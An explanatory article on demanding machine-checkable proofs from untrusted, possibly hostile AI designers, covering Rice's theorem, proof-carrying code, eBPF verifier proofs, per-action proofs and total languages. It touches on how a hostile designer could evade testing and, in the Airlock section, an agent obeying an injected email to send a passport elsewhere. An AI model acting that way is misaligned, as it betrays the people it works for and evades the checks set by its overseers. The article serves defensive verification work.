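# Requiring machine-checkable proofs with AI-designed agents

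## What does it mean to demand a proof along with a design?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, chip or protocol meets a written specification. Every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. Engineers mostly apply this method to their own work, but some AI safety researchers want to apply it to designs from a source nobody has reason to trust.

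Suppose a person or institution (the receiver) asks a very capable AI system (the designer) to design an agent, a program that will act on its own, for instance by ordering supplies and paying for them. The designer returns several million lines of code, and the receiver has to decide whether to run the agent. Reading the code won't settle this, because there is too much of it and a designer that knows far more than the receiver can write passages whose effect the receiver misjudges. Testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to test, and a hostile designer could produce an agent that behaves well only in those.

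The receiver of a design states in formal logic what the agent must or must not do, and rejects any design that comes without a proof of that statement. A small program that the receiver trusts checks the proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can demand safety proofs even from advanced AI systems whose workings they cannot follow, because a proof's validity does not depend on the aims of whoever produced it.

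### Why the receiver cannot just build an inspector

One reason to require a proof with each design is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible design, whether it is safe. This follows from a result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Rice's result was about the sets of numbers that programs generate, but computer scientists now usually state it for behaviour in general. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no general method can decide for every program whether it has the property.

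Suppose an inspector could tell, for every program, whether it ever spends more than its limit. Take any program A and any input, and write a new program B that first runs A on that input, with A cut off from all means of payment, and then spends twice the limit if A finishes. B overspends exactly when A finishes, so the inspector could determine whether A finishes by reading B's text, without running B. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine this for every A and every input (the halting problem), so the inspector cannot exist. Much the same construction works for other properties of behaviour. It does not work for properties of the text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, which a program can check by counting.

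Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. They show that even with a function that correctly marks each output of an AI system as acceptable or not, no program can decide for an arbitrary system whether all its outputs would pass. But they also conclude that one can build infinitely many systems that carry the guarantee, by starting from a finite set of components with proven properties and combining them only by operations that preserve those properties. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which concerns arbitrary programs. Rice himself added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

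*On Controllability of AI* (2020) grants the point in theory but disputes it in practice. It argues that because few AI researchers work on safety, the first general AI will most likely be an arbitrary one, with a probability of around 91%. This estimate is loose because it treats a share of researchers as a probability. The underlying worry is fair, though, because a receiver who accepts any design does face Rice's theorem in full. Refusing designs without proofs avoids this, but we cannot use computability theory to predict whether companies in a race would refuse them.

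Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could decide everything about them by trying every case. But this is impractical, since Melo and colleagues point out that one megabit of memory already allows 2^1,000,000 states. They propose instead to build AI systems that are certain to halt, and they titled the journal version of their paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Halting alone does not resolve it, because Rice had shown that undecidability also holds for functions that return a value on every input. In Melo and colleagues' example, a neural network with inputs of L bits, the question is decidable because the input length is fixed, and exhaustive checking would take 2^L trials.

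### Finding a proof and checking one

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof checker, because the checker only has to decide whether a particular file is a proof that the design is safe. This is easier than the inspector's job of deciding whether the design is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can recognise, so a machine can also decide whether any finite sequence of formulas is a proof in the system. The checker tests whether each line of the file is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, and it finishes because the file has finitely many lines. It then compares the last line with the statement that the receiver asked for.

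Finding a proof is harder than checking one. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns readers not to confuse a test for whether something is a proof with a test for whether a statement is provable. Theories of any real strength usually have no test for provability, so one has to search for a proof. The lecture notes *Computability theory* describe the crudest search, which goes through all possible strings and checks whether any of them encodes a proof of the statement. This search will eventually find a proof if one exists, though it could take longer than the age of the universe. Otherwise it runs forever, and the person running it may never learn that there is no proof.

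The proof requirement makes the designer responsible for finding the proof. A capable designer presumably has some idea why its design works and can start from there. It may also use guesswork, heuristics or a neural network, since how the proof is found does not affect whether it is valid. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, makes the same point about mathematics. A reader can believe a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem without understanding the tools that found it, provided that a simple, independent checker accepts the proof.

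Requiring a proof means refusing some safe designs, such as one whose proof is missing a step, so a refusal does not show whether a design is dangerous. Checking a proof can also take a long time even when the check is guaranteed to finish, so a receiver will want to limit the length of proofs. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint with sweeping claims about the limits of verification, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) correctly notes that an agent that must prove each action safe cannot carry out safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity.

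Some of the loss is unavoidable even with unlimited patience, because whichever theory the receiver chooses, provided it proves only truths, some agents that never overspend will have no proof of this in it. Suppose every such agent did have a proof. The receiver could then search side by side for a proof and for a case of overspending. One search would have to succeed, since trying enough inputs for long enough will eventually expose any agent that can overspend. The receiver would then have the inspector that Rice ruled out. This limit on proof is closely related to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable.

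For example, suppose an agent searches through all derivations in ZFC, the standard axiom system of set theory, and overspends as soon as it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the agent never overspends, but ZFC can't prove this, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. This agent has no practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that unprovability is relative to one system, since a stronger system can always take the missing statement as an axiom. The receiver then has to believe the axiom and must never let the designer choose it, because anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. ZFC is more than enough for ordinary mathematics, so designers will probably fail to supply a proof far more often because they couldn't find one than because none exists.

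### What the receiver still has to trust

The receiver's demand takes the form of a specification, a statement in formal logic of what a program must or must not do. People write proofs about specifications in a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean that helps to build proofs and checks them mechanically. The user usually types a script full of calls to search procedures. The software turns the script into explicit steps, and a small component called the kernel checks whether they are valid, so a faulty search procedure can't let a false theorem through. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching system whose whole trusted checker is 234 lines long. An automatic test makes sure that the checker imports nothing from the search code.

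A checker must above all be sound, meaning that everything it accepts is actually proved. Wrongly accepting a proof is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because a wrong rejection loses the receiver only one design, while a wrong acceptance defeats the purpose of requiring a proof. Checkers do have soundness defects. For example, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, records the repair of one in Lean's kernel.

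The trusted computing base is everything outside the proof that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the checker, the hardware and the specification. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) tried to find out how small it could be for proof-carrying code, a scheme in which untrusted suppliers send machine code together with a proof that it is safe to run. They got it under 2,700 lines, of which 1,865 were specification. More than half of the specification described what each processor instruction does, while the safety property itself took 105 lines.

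Appel and colleagues insist that the statement of the theorem, with every definition it uses, must come from a trusted source. A designer that could choose the statement might prove something irrelevant or empty, and an accurate checker would accept it. Pollack separates two questions about any machine-checked proof. The first is whether the file is a valid derivation, a formal question that a machine can answer. The second is whether the theorem means what its supplier claims, an informal question that somebody has to answer by reading the statement and thinking about it.

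### A spending limit, proved and then broken

A very small agent is enough to show how the second question can go wrong. The agent keeps a running total, `spent`, which starts at 0. Whenever it wants to buy something at price `cost`, it runs these lines:

```
if spent + cost <= limit:
    pay(cost)
    spent = spent + cost
```

The specification requires that `spent` never exceed `limit`. The proof is by induction, showing that this condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. At the start, `spent` is 0 and `limit` is not negative, so the condition holds. Now assume it holds before a purchase. If the test fails, nothing changes and the condition still holds. If the test succeeds, `spent` becomes `spent + cost`, which is at most `limit` because the test passed. The condition therefore holds after any number of purchases.

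No amount of testing could cover all those sequences. Gumbau Mezquita proves that any verifier whose verdict depends only on how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs will keep certifying some changing system that violates the property all along. Gumbau Mezquita takes this to cover every verifier that terminates, but the proof doesn't apply to a checker that reads the program together with an inductive argument. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust testing, but not to distrust proofs.

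Now suppose the agent runs on a machine that stores these quantities as 8-bit unsigned numbers, which range from 0 to 255. A sum of 256 or more wraps around, meaning the machine keeps the remainder after subtracting 256. The limit is 200, the agent has spent 190, and it tries to buy something for 100.

| | Ordinary whole numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| `spent + cost` | 290 | 34 |
| Is it at most 200? | no, purchase refused | yes, purchase made |
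| `spent` afterwards | 190 | 34 |
| Money actually spent | 190 | 290 |

The agent has spent 90 more than its limit, but its recorded total is only 34. It will approve every purchase that makes the sum overflow, because the recorded total is at most 200 and a price is at most 255, so a sum that wraps comes out at 199 or less, which is under the limit. A tester who tried only purchases of 55 or less would miss the error, because those sums never wrap.

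The proof is still valid. The induction works unchanged with wrapped sums, because the machine stores the same value it has just tested, and 34 is no more than 200. But the theorem limits only the record, and the receiver wanted a limit on the money. With ordinary whole numbers, the record and the money always agree, so one could prove a limit on the money too. That second theorem would be false for the 8-bit machine. A theorem proved about a model applies to a real machine only as far as the model matches the machine.

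Better modelling fixes this failure. Real processors use arithmetic that wraps, as Appel and colleagues note, and the receiver can describe this in the logic. The receiver can also add to the model a whole number of any size, `paid`, that tracks the money spent, and demand a proof that `paid` never exceeds `limit`. No such proof exists for the program above, because it can exceed the limit. The designer would have to change the test to `cost <= limit - spent`. Because `spent` is never above `limit`, the subtraction cannot drop below zero. After a purchase that passes the test, the total is at most `limit`, and therefore at most 255, so the addition does not wrap and `spent` stays equal to `paid`. In the case above, 100 is more than the remaining 10, so the agent refuses the purchase.

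Even then, `paid` is a quantity in a model. The bank may add a fee to each transfer, or the agent may find the password to a second account. If the model includes neither possibility, the proof can't rule them out. Pollack makes the general point that engineers verify against a model of the physical world, and no model of the world is complete.

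## How can a program carry a proof that its receiver checks?

The proof about the spending agent covered three readable lines, but a processor runs machine code, so a receiver needs a theorem about the machine code. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced proof-carrying code and showed how to get such a theorem. The receiver was a kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. Running an application's code inside the kernel can make the application faster, but a single write to the wrong memory address there can crash the whole computer.

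The receiver first publishes a safety policy with three parts. The first is a procedure that turns any submitted program into a logical formula, called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The second is a list of axioms and rules that proofs may use. The third is the precondition, which is what the receiver promises will be true when the code starts, such as which register (a storage slot in the processor) holds which address.

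The designer computes the verification condition of its program, finds a proof of it, and sends the code and proof in one file. Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the receiver recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that condition. The receiver can then run the code any number of times without any run-time checks.

### From instructions to a formula

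Necula and Lee define safety with an imaginary processor. It works like the DEC Alpha they used, except that it checks every memory access and gets stuck at a forbidden one. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. Once someone has proved that every check would succeed, the real Alpha can skip the checks and behave the same way.

In their example, the operating-system kernel keeps a table with an entry for each application. An entry consists of two 8-byte words, a tag and a data word. The application may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Before starting the application's code, the operating-system kernel puts the address of the entry in register `r0`. The precondition therefore states that the code may read at `r0` and at `r0 + 8`, and that it may write at `r0 + 8` if the word at `r0` is not zero. Here is a shortened version of the program that Necula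 and Lee use:

```
    LDQ r2, 0(r0)     load the tag into r2
    BEQ r2, L1        if r2 is zero, jump to L1
    STQ r1, 8(r0)     store r1 in the data word
L1: RET               return
```

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction, it computes what has to be true beforehand for the rest of the program to be safe.

| Instruction | What has to be true just before it |
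|---|---|
| `RET` | nothing |
| `STQ r1, 8(r0)` | the code may write at `r0 + 8` |
| `BEQ r2, L1` | if `r2` is not zero, the code may write at `r0 + 8` |
| `LDQ r2, 0(r0)` | the code may read at `r0`, and if the word at `r0` is not zero, it may write at `r0 + 8` |

In the last row, the generator has replaced `r2` with "the word at `r0`", because that is what the load puts there. The verification condition is that the precondition implies this last row, whatever the registers and the memory contain:

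```
for every r0 and every memory:
    precondition implies
        may_read(r0) and (word(r0) ≠ 0 implies may_write(r0 + 8))
```

The proof is short, since the precondition contains both parts. If the designer had left out the `BEQ` line, the formula would require permission to write regardless of the tag's value. The precondition doesn't give this permission, so there would be no proof.

Necula and Lee's own program has seven instructions and reaches the tag by adding 8 to an address and later subtracting 8. The proof needs a rule that the subtraction restores the original address. Because sums wrap around on a 64-bit machine, this rule holds only for numbers from 0 to 2^64 − 1. The precondition therefore also states that `r0` lies in this range. The policy models the kind of arithmetic that let the spending agent exceed its limit.

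### Checking a proof by checking types

A type describes what kind of value an expression has, such as a number or a list of names. A type-checker rejects a program that passes a list to a function that expects a number. Necula and Lee write their proofs in LF, a small typed language in which each formula corresponds to a type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type. In LF, the rule for inferring B from A and "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of "A implies B" and a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Applying it to a proof of something else is a type error.

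The receiver therefore only has to run a type-checker and check that the resulting type matches the verification condition. Necula and Lee's checker is about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds for the seven-instruction program.

If someone alters the code on its way to the receiver, the formula to be proved usually changes and the old proof no longer fits, while altering the proof usually makes it invalid or turns it into a proof of something else. If an altered file still passes the check, its code obeys the policy, because the receiver has checked a proof about the code it received. A digital signature shows who sent the code but not that the code is safe, since a trusted sender can sign an unsafe program by mistake.

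Necula and Lee's claim that undetected tampering is harmless is true only for harms that the policy rules out. In the program above, an attacker could change `r1` to `r5` in the store instruction. The code would then write a different value into the data word, but the formula would stay the same because `r1` does not occur in it. A receiver who cares which value the code stores has to include that requirement in the policy or also use a signature.

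### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small routine that decides whether to pass each packet arriving from a network to an application. Because it runs so often, speed matters. Necula and Lee's policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. The filter could jump only forwards, which guarantees that it finishes, and it could not change certain registers.

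They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. Filter 1 accepts all Internet Protocol (IP) packets, and filter 2 accepts only those from a given network. Filter 3 accepts traffic between two given networks, including the packets that computers use to look up each other's hardware addresses. Filter 4 accepts packets for a given TCP port, the number that identifies a service on a computer.

| Filter | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Time to check the proof (milliseconds) |
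|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof that needed no human help. When it got stuck, a programmer had to add a fact about arithmetic, for instance that a number greater than zero is at least zero.

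Necula and Lee compared speeds by running equivalent filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy university network. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which interprets a filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs, took about ten times as long per packet as the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters were also about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code, even though Necula and Lee had relaxed the memory rules for that method. Filters in the safe part of the language Modula-3 were slower too. Filter 4 had to process 1,200 packets to make up the time spent checking its proof when compared with BPF, and 28,000 when compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, that would take about one second and half a minute, respectively.

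The experiment is good evidence that proofs can be checked quickly, but much weaker evidence about finding them, because none of the four filters contains a loop. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass, such as `spent` never exceeding `limit`. Necula and Lee's system could not find invariants, so they wrote them by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, whose proof then took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs for assembly programs in general. They also warned that proofs could grow exponentially in programs with long sequences of conditionals.

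A designer who can't prove that an access is safe can add a test to the program just before that access. This makes the proof easy but slows the program a little.

### Removing the formula generator from the trusted base

The receiver of proof-carrying code has to trust the generator, because an error in it would make the receiver check a valid proof of the wrong formula. Appel (2001) reports in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that the generator in Cedilla Systems' implementation had 23,000 lines of C. The receiver also had to trust rules about types that people had justified only on paper.

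Appel's foundational version has no generator. The receiver writes down in logic how each machine instruction relates the machine's state before it to the state after it. To impose a policy, the receiver deletes the steps it wants to forbid. In Appel's example, a load instruction has a next state only if its address lies between 0 and 999. A program is safe if, wherever in memory the receiver loads it, every state it can reach has a next state. The designer proves this directly from the description of the machine. Any rule that the generator used to apply, and any rule about types, becomes a lemma that the designer must also prove. This is how Appel and colleagues could later make the trusted computing base so small. The approach also lets the designer invent a new type system and prove in the same file that the system works.

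The drawback is that the proofs are harder to find. Appel advised learning from type-checking rather than from earlier work on proving programs correct. A compiler for a typed language tracks the type of each variable. If it keeps this information through to machine code, it can record what each register holds at each point in the program, for example that register 3 points to a pair of integers. These facts are the invariants that the proof needs, so software can generate the proof without human help.

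This explains why the practical policies concerned memory and types. Necula's second case study, for example, required an assembly routine to respect the way a compiler for the language ML lays out numbers, pairs and lists in memory. The receiver can write such a policy once and apply it to every program. There is no similar source of invariants for a program's purpose, such as ordering the supplies that a customer needs. Somebody would have to formalise each purpose separately, and the designer would have to find a new proof each time. The logic does allow broader policies. Necula and Lee pointed out that a policy could require a program to release its locks or limit its use of resources, but they left the experiments for later.

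Even memory safety took years of work. Appel's project began in 1999 and had all its components by 2005, according to Princeton University's history of the project, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*. Given a program in Standard ML, the system was designed to produce machine code for SPARC processors and a proof that this code was memory-safe. An agent with such a proof could still overspend, but a proof that it never overspends also relies on memory safety, because a stray write could change the value of `spent`.

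### Proofs for the Linux kernel

eBPF, BPF's widely used successor in Linux, lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to manage or monitor network traffic. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how a component called the verifier analyses each program when a user loads it, before Linux translates it into machine instructions. The program normally comes without a proof, so the verifier is subject to the limits set by Rice's theorem, and it rejects some safe programs.

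*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up `usize` bytes and the second at most 800 − `usize`, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks each quantity separately. It calculates that the second record could start anywhere from 0 to 800 and be up to 800 bytes long, so it rejects the program because the record might end at byte 1,600.

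Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed to the Linux developers that a proof should settle such cases. When the verifier gets stuck, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails. A solver outside the kernel returns a proof that no values can make the formula true, and a checker inside the kernel examines the proof. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and the main idea is that `usize` + (800 − `usize`) = 800.

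This method accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The receiver doesn't have to trust the solver. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers have more than 500,000, according to Sun. The largest proofs, at over 8 megabytes, took up to about 3 seconds to check, but these are exceptional. Cai and colleagues measured 12 to 13 microseconds for 98.6% of the proofs in their tests.

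Each of these proofs concerns the design, because it holds for every input that takes the program along the given path. But each proof supplies only one missing fact, while the verifier does the rest of the analysis and constructs the formula. The receiver therefore has to trust far more than in Appel's version. The checker also needs scrutiny. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's checker and wrote a replacement that they proved sound.

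Other projects require more from the designer. Cai and colleagues describe Proof-Carrying BPF, in which the compiler predicts where the verifier will get stuck and stores the proofs in the program file. With *VEP* (2025), programmers annotate their C code with the properties they want, one tool verifies the annotated code, and a small checker examines the bytecode compiled from it. These proofs also concern the design, and they can cover correctness as well as memory safety. ExoBPF, an earlier attempt to bring proof-carrying code to eBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large, which is probably a good reason to require only the facts that the verifier is missing.

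### Proofs for single actions

An agent built on a language model has no readable code from which to derive a verification condition for its decisions. Two proposals from 2026 avoid this problem by requiring a proof with each action instead of a proof about the agent.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), two parties write their agreement in a formal language. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time it uses a tool, it must supply a Lean proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the operation, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock itself works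 out the statement to prove from the contract, a model of the tool and the information available to the agent, much as Necula and Lee's receiver computes its own verification condition.

Suppose the agent reads an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and it tries to comply. It can't prove that this respects the contract, so the Airlock sends nothing. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the attack or the agent's motives. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment for any agent, including a malicious one.

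The theorem assumes that the Airlock isolates the agent and that the tool models match the world. Any flaw in the contract is also a flaw in what the theorem guarantees. For instance, an AI model with a fixed prompt rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as correct. The agent therefore proves that the recorded rating is at least 7, but the family may still get a bad hotel.

The spending agent came with one proof that covered all its purchases, whereas an agent in the Airlock needs a new proof for each payment. Checking each payment separately lets the receiver use an agent that nobody understands, and replace it without any new proof about the agent. But the receiver learns nothing about what the agent would do outside the Airlock, and can't tell in advance whether it will find the proofs it needs to finish the job. If the deadline passes before the job is finished, the Airlock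 ends the contract and refunds the 300 euros it was holding as the agency's payment.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, also wants a proof with each action, but as a short cryptographic certificate. A compiler turns the policy into an algebraic expression that equals zero exactly when the action complies. For example, the condition that the payee x is account 5 or account 9 becomes (x − 5)²(x − 9)². If the policy also requires the amount a to equal the invoice i, the compiler adds (a − i)², and the sum is zero only if both conditions hold. The certificate shows that some values make the whole expression zero. The receiver can check it without repeating the computation, and in some versions without seeing private data such as the invoice.

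Such a certificate applies only to a single action and to the policy as encoded. Unlike a formal proof, it depends on cryptographic assumptions and carries a small probability of error. Gabbay is still working on the implementation and gives no timings, so it is too early to compare its speed with that of the packet filters. The receiver would also have to trust the compiler that turns policies into algebra, just as Necula and Lee's receiver had to trust the formula generator.

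## Can designs be written so that proofs are easier to obtain?

The packet filters that Necula and Lee tested could only jump forwards, so they always finished and nobody had to prove that they would. A receiver can constrain whole agents in a similar way by accepting only designs written in a restricted language or developed by a set method. Some proofs then become unnecessary and others get shorter, but the designer has fewer ways to build the agent.

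### Languages in which every program finishes

In a total language, every program either finishes or keeps producing output. David Turner proposed such languages for everyday programming in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) and again in *Total Functional Programming* (2004). He wrote programs as equations and wanted to reason about them as in school algebra, which doesn't work if a program can run forever. Take this definition:

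```
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

If we define `loop n = 1 + loop n`, evaluating `loop 0` never finishes. But if we treat the definition as an equation between numbers, we can subtract `loop n` from both sides and get 0 = 1, from which anything follows. Turner points out that in ordinary functional languages we can't even assume that e − e = 0, because evaluating e might never finish. In a total language this equation always holds, and ordinary induction is valid.

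A function is recursive if its definition calls the function itself. Turner's compiler would accept a recursive function only if each such call is on a part of the argument that the function received. This definition, which adds up a list of prices, passes:

```
total []             = 0
total (price : rest) = price + total rest
```

The first line covers the empty list. The second splits a list into its first price and the rest, and calls `total` only on the rest. Since every list is finite, the calls must eventually reach the empty list. The compiler rejects the next definition, a fast way to compute x to the power n, where `n / 2` rounds down:

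```
power x n = 1                            if n is 0
          = power (x * x) (n / 2)        if n is even
          = x * power (x * x) (n / 2)    if n is odd
```

This function also always finishes, because repeated halving brings any whole number to 0. But the compiler checks only the form of the definition, and it recognises `n − 1` as a part of n but not `n / 2`. Turner's solution turns n into a list of binary digits and works through the list. For n = 1,000 the list has ten digits, so the new version is about as fast as the old one.

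No compiler can accept exactly the programs that finish, because that would solve the halting problem. A language can accept more of them by letting the designer supply a termination measure, a whole number that provably gets smaller with every recursive call. For `power`, n works. Turner left such proofs out because he wanted a language for first-year students, but a receiver who already demands proofs has little reason to leave them out.

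Turner also required every basic operation to return a value, so that 0 / 0 = 0. This prevents a crash, but an agent that calculates its average price per purchase before buying anything would get a meaningless 0 and no error message.

The receiver has to trust the termination checker, though the checker can itself be proved sound. *A predicative analysis of structural recursion* presents a termination checker called foetus and proves that every function it accepts terminates.

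### Agents that run forever

An agent usually shouldn't finish, since it has to keep answering requests. Turner therefore distinguished data, which is finite, from codata, which can be infinite, such as the stream of offers that a purchasing agent receives. He described an operating system as a function from a stream of requests to a stream of responses. Such a program should be productive, meaning that the next piece of output always arrives after finitely many steps. The compiler can ensure this by requiring the function to put out at least one piece before it calls itself:

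```
agent spent (price : offers)
    = buy    : agent (spent + price) offers    if price <= limit - spent
    = refuse : agent spent offers              otherwise
```

Both cases begin with a response, so the compiler accepts the definition. If the designer changed the last line to `= agent spent offers`, the agent would skip offers it can't afford. If every later offer were too expensive, it would keep reading offers and never respond again. The compiler rejects this version because the last line calls `agent` without first outputting a response.

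sigfpe (2007), in *Data and Codata*, contrasts the two rules. A function on data has to take its argument apart before it calls itself, whereas a function that produces codata may call itself first but has to wrap the result in a new piece of output. Telford and Turner, in *Ensuring Termination in ESFP*, want the compiler to enforce both rules automatically.

Some productive programs break the rule for codata. A well-known program for listing the prime numbers drops numbers until it reaches the next prime, much as the rejected agent skips offers. It keeps producing output only because there are infinitely many primes, a fact the compiler doesn't have. Turner reports that writing this program in his language requires building in a bound on the gap between consecutive primes. Proving productivity directly can be hard even for experts. According to *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes*, a textbook exercise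 on the correctness of a related program came with an incorrect hint.

### What totality leaves undecided

Totality rules out programs that hang, but it doesn't make other properties of behaviour decidable. Let M be any program that takes no input, and define:

```
halted n = 1    if M finishes within n steps
         = 0    otherwise
```

This function is total, because it simulates M for at most n steps and then stops. It is always 0 exactly when M never finishes. A method that decided for every total function whether it is always 0 would therefore solve the halting problem. Similarly, an agent could compute `halted n` at its n-th purchase and overspend if the result is 1, so whether it ever overspends depends on whether M ever finishes. The limit behind Rice's theorem remains, and the receiver still needs a proof.

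Meyer and Ritchie reached a similar result early in the study of such languages. *The complexity of loop programs* (1967) examined programs whose loops all run a number of times fixed in advance. The blogger egdaylight quotes their conclusion that no perfect method for improving code can exist even for these programs, which always finish. But Meyer and Ritchie also warned against reading too much into undecidability, since the cases that matter most in practice may still be solvable.

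The receiver can find out whether a total program breaks a rule on any single input by running it and waiting for it to finish, whereas a program in an ordinary language might never finish. Even a total program can take a very long time, though. Turner's language can express Ackermann's function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. The textbook definition reaches this value by adding 1 at a time, so no computer will ever finish the calculation. A receiver who needs answers by a deadline has to demand a time limit separately.

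### Programs that a total language cannot express

Every total language lacks some programs that always finish, including an interpreter for the language itself. Suppose there were one, a function `run p n` that returns the result of program number p on input n. Then one could also write:

```
beyond n = run n n + 1
```

This program would have some number k. By definition, `beyond k` equals `run k k + 1`. But `run k k` is the result of program k on input k, which is `beyond k`. So `beyond k` would equal `beyond k + 1`, which is impossible for a number.

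The argument assumes that the interpreter receives programs as numbers or an equivalent form such as text. In 2016 Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published a self-interpreter for a total language, using a different definition of an interpreter. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, showed that practically any total language has a self-interpreter under their definition, and concluded that the field needs a better one. The impossibility result still applies to an agent that receives code as a file.

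Such an agent can't run whatever code it receives, such as a plug-in or a proposed successor. The usual solution is a step limit. The function `run_for steps p n` simulates program p for at most `steps` steps and returns either the result or a timeout message. It is total because the number of remaining steps goes down each time. Alternatively, the interpreter can output "still working" after every step, which makes it productive. Productivity is a weak guarantee, though, because an agent that outputs "still working" forever is also productive.

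Turner mentions two other ways around the problem. One can write the interpreter in a slightly stronger total language, and a total language can still express its own compiler, which he considered far more important in practice.

The loss is probably small for a receiver who would require a proof of termination anyway. Turner cites a result of Gödel's which implies that Turner's language can express every function whose termination can be proved from the usual first-order axioms for its data. A designer could submit other functions only by proving termination from stronger axioms.

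### Types that contain the specification

Rocq and Lean check proofs by checking types, as Necula and Lee did, but their proofs can be about programs written in the same language. The computer scientist Philip Wadler calls the underlying correspondence between formulas and types "Propositions as Types".

A dependent type is a type that mentions values. For example, the payment function of the spending agent could have this type:

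```
pay : (cost : Nat) → (cost ≤ limit - spent) → Receipt
```

The function `pay` takes a price and a proof that the price is within the remaining budget, and returns a receipt. A program that calls `pay` without this proof doesn't compile. The soundness of the whole system depends on totality, because a function that could call itself forever without returning could have any type, and would therefore count as a proof of any statement.

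In *QED at Large*, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) work through a larger example in Rocq, a program that decides whether a string matches a pattern. For instance, the pattern a*b stands for any number of a's followed by a b, so "aaab" matches it. They first define matching with seven rules. They then give the program a type that requires it to return, for every pattern and string, either a proof that the two match or a proof that they don't. If the type required only a yes or a no, a program that always answered no would satisfy it.

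The definition Ringer and colleagues follow has a case that only moves brackets, from (ab)c to a(bc). This breaks Turner's rule, because a(bc) is not part of (ab)c. Ringer and colleagues therefore supply an ordering in which every recursive call is on a smaller term and no sequence of terms can keep getting smaller forever.

Users of a program that returns proofs with its answers may need only the answers. Rocq can extract an ordinary OCaml program that leaves out the proofs, so they add no computation when it runs. In effect, Rocq turns a proof that every string either matches or doesn't into a program that finds out which. But the receiver has to trust the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler, or require proofs about them as well. The seven rules could also be wrong. Ringer and colleagues guard against this by connecting their program to an independently written Rocq theory of regular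 languages.

### Developing a program in proven steps

From the late 1960s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra urged programmers to develop a program together with its proof, so that it is correct by construction, instead of trying to prove it correct afterward. The B method, which dates from the late 1980s, turned this into an industrial process. A developer starts with an abstract description of what the program must achieve and replaces it step by step with something closer to code. At each step, software generates the statements that must be true for the new version to be a refinement of the old one, meaning that it can do only what the old version allowed. The proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 also relies on refinement.

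Suppose an agent with budget b wants to buy as many items as possible at a price p of at least 1. Let q be the number of items.

| Step | Program | What the designer has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | choose a `q` with `q*p <= b` and `b < (q+1)*p` | such a `q` exists |
| 2 | `q = 0`; while `(q+1)*p <= b`: `q = q+1` | the loop ends with a `q` that step 1 allows |
| 3 | `q = 0`; `r = b`; while `p <= r`: `q = q+1`, `r = r-p` | `r` always equals `b - q*p` |

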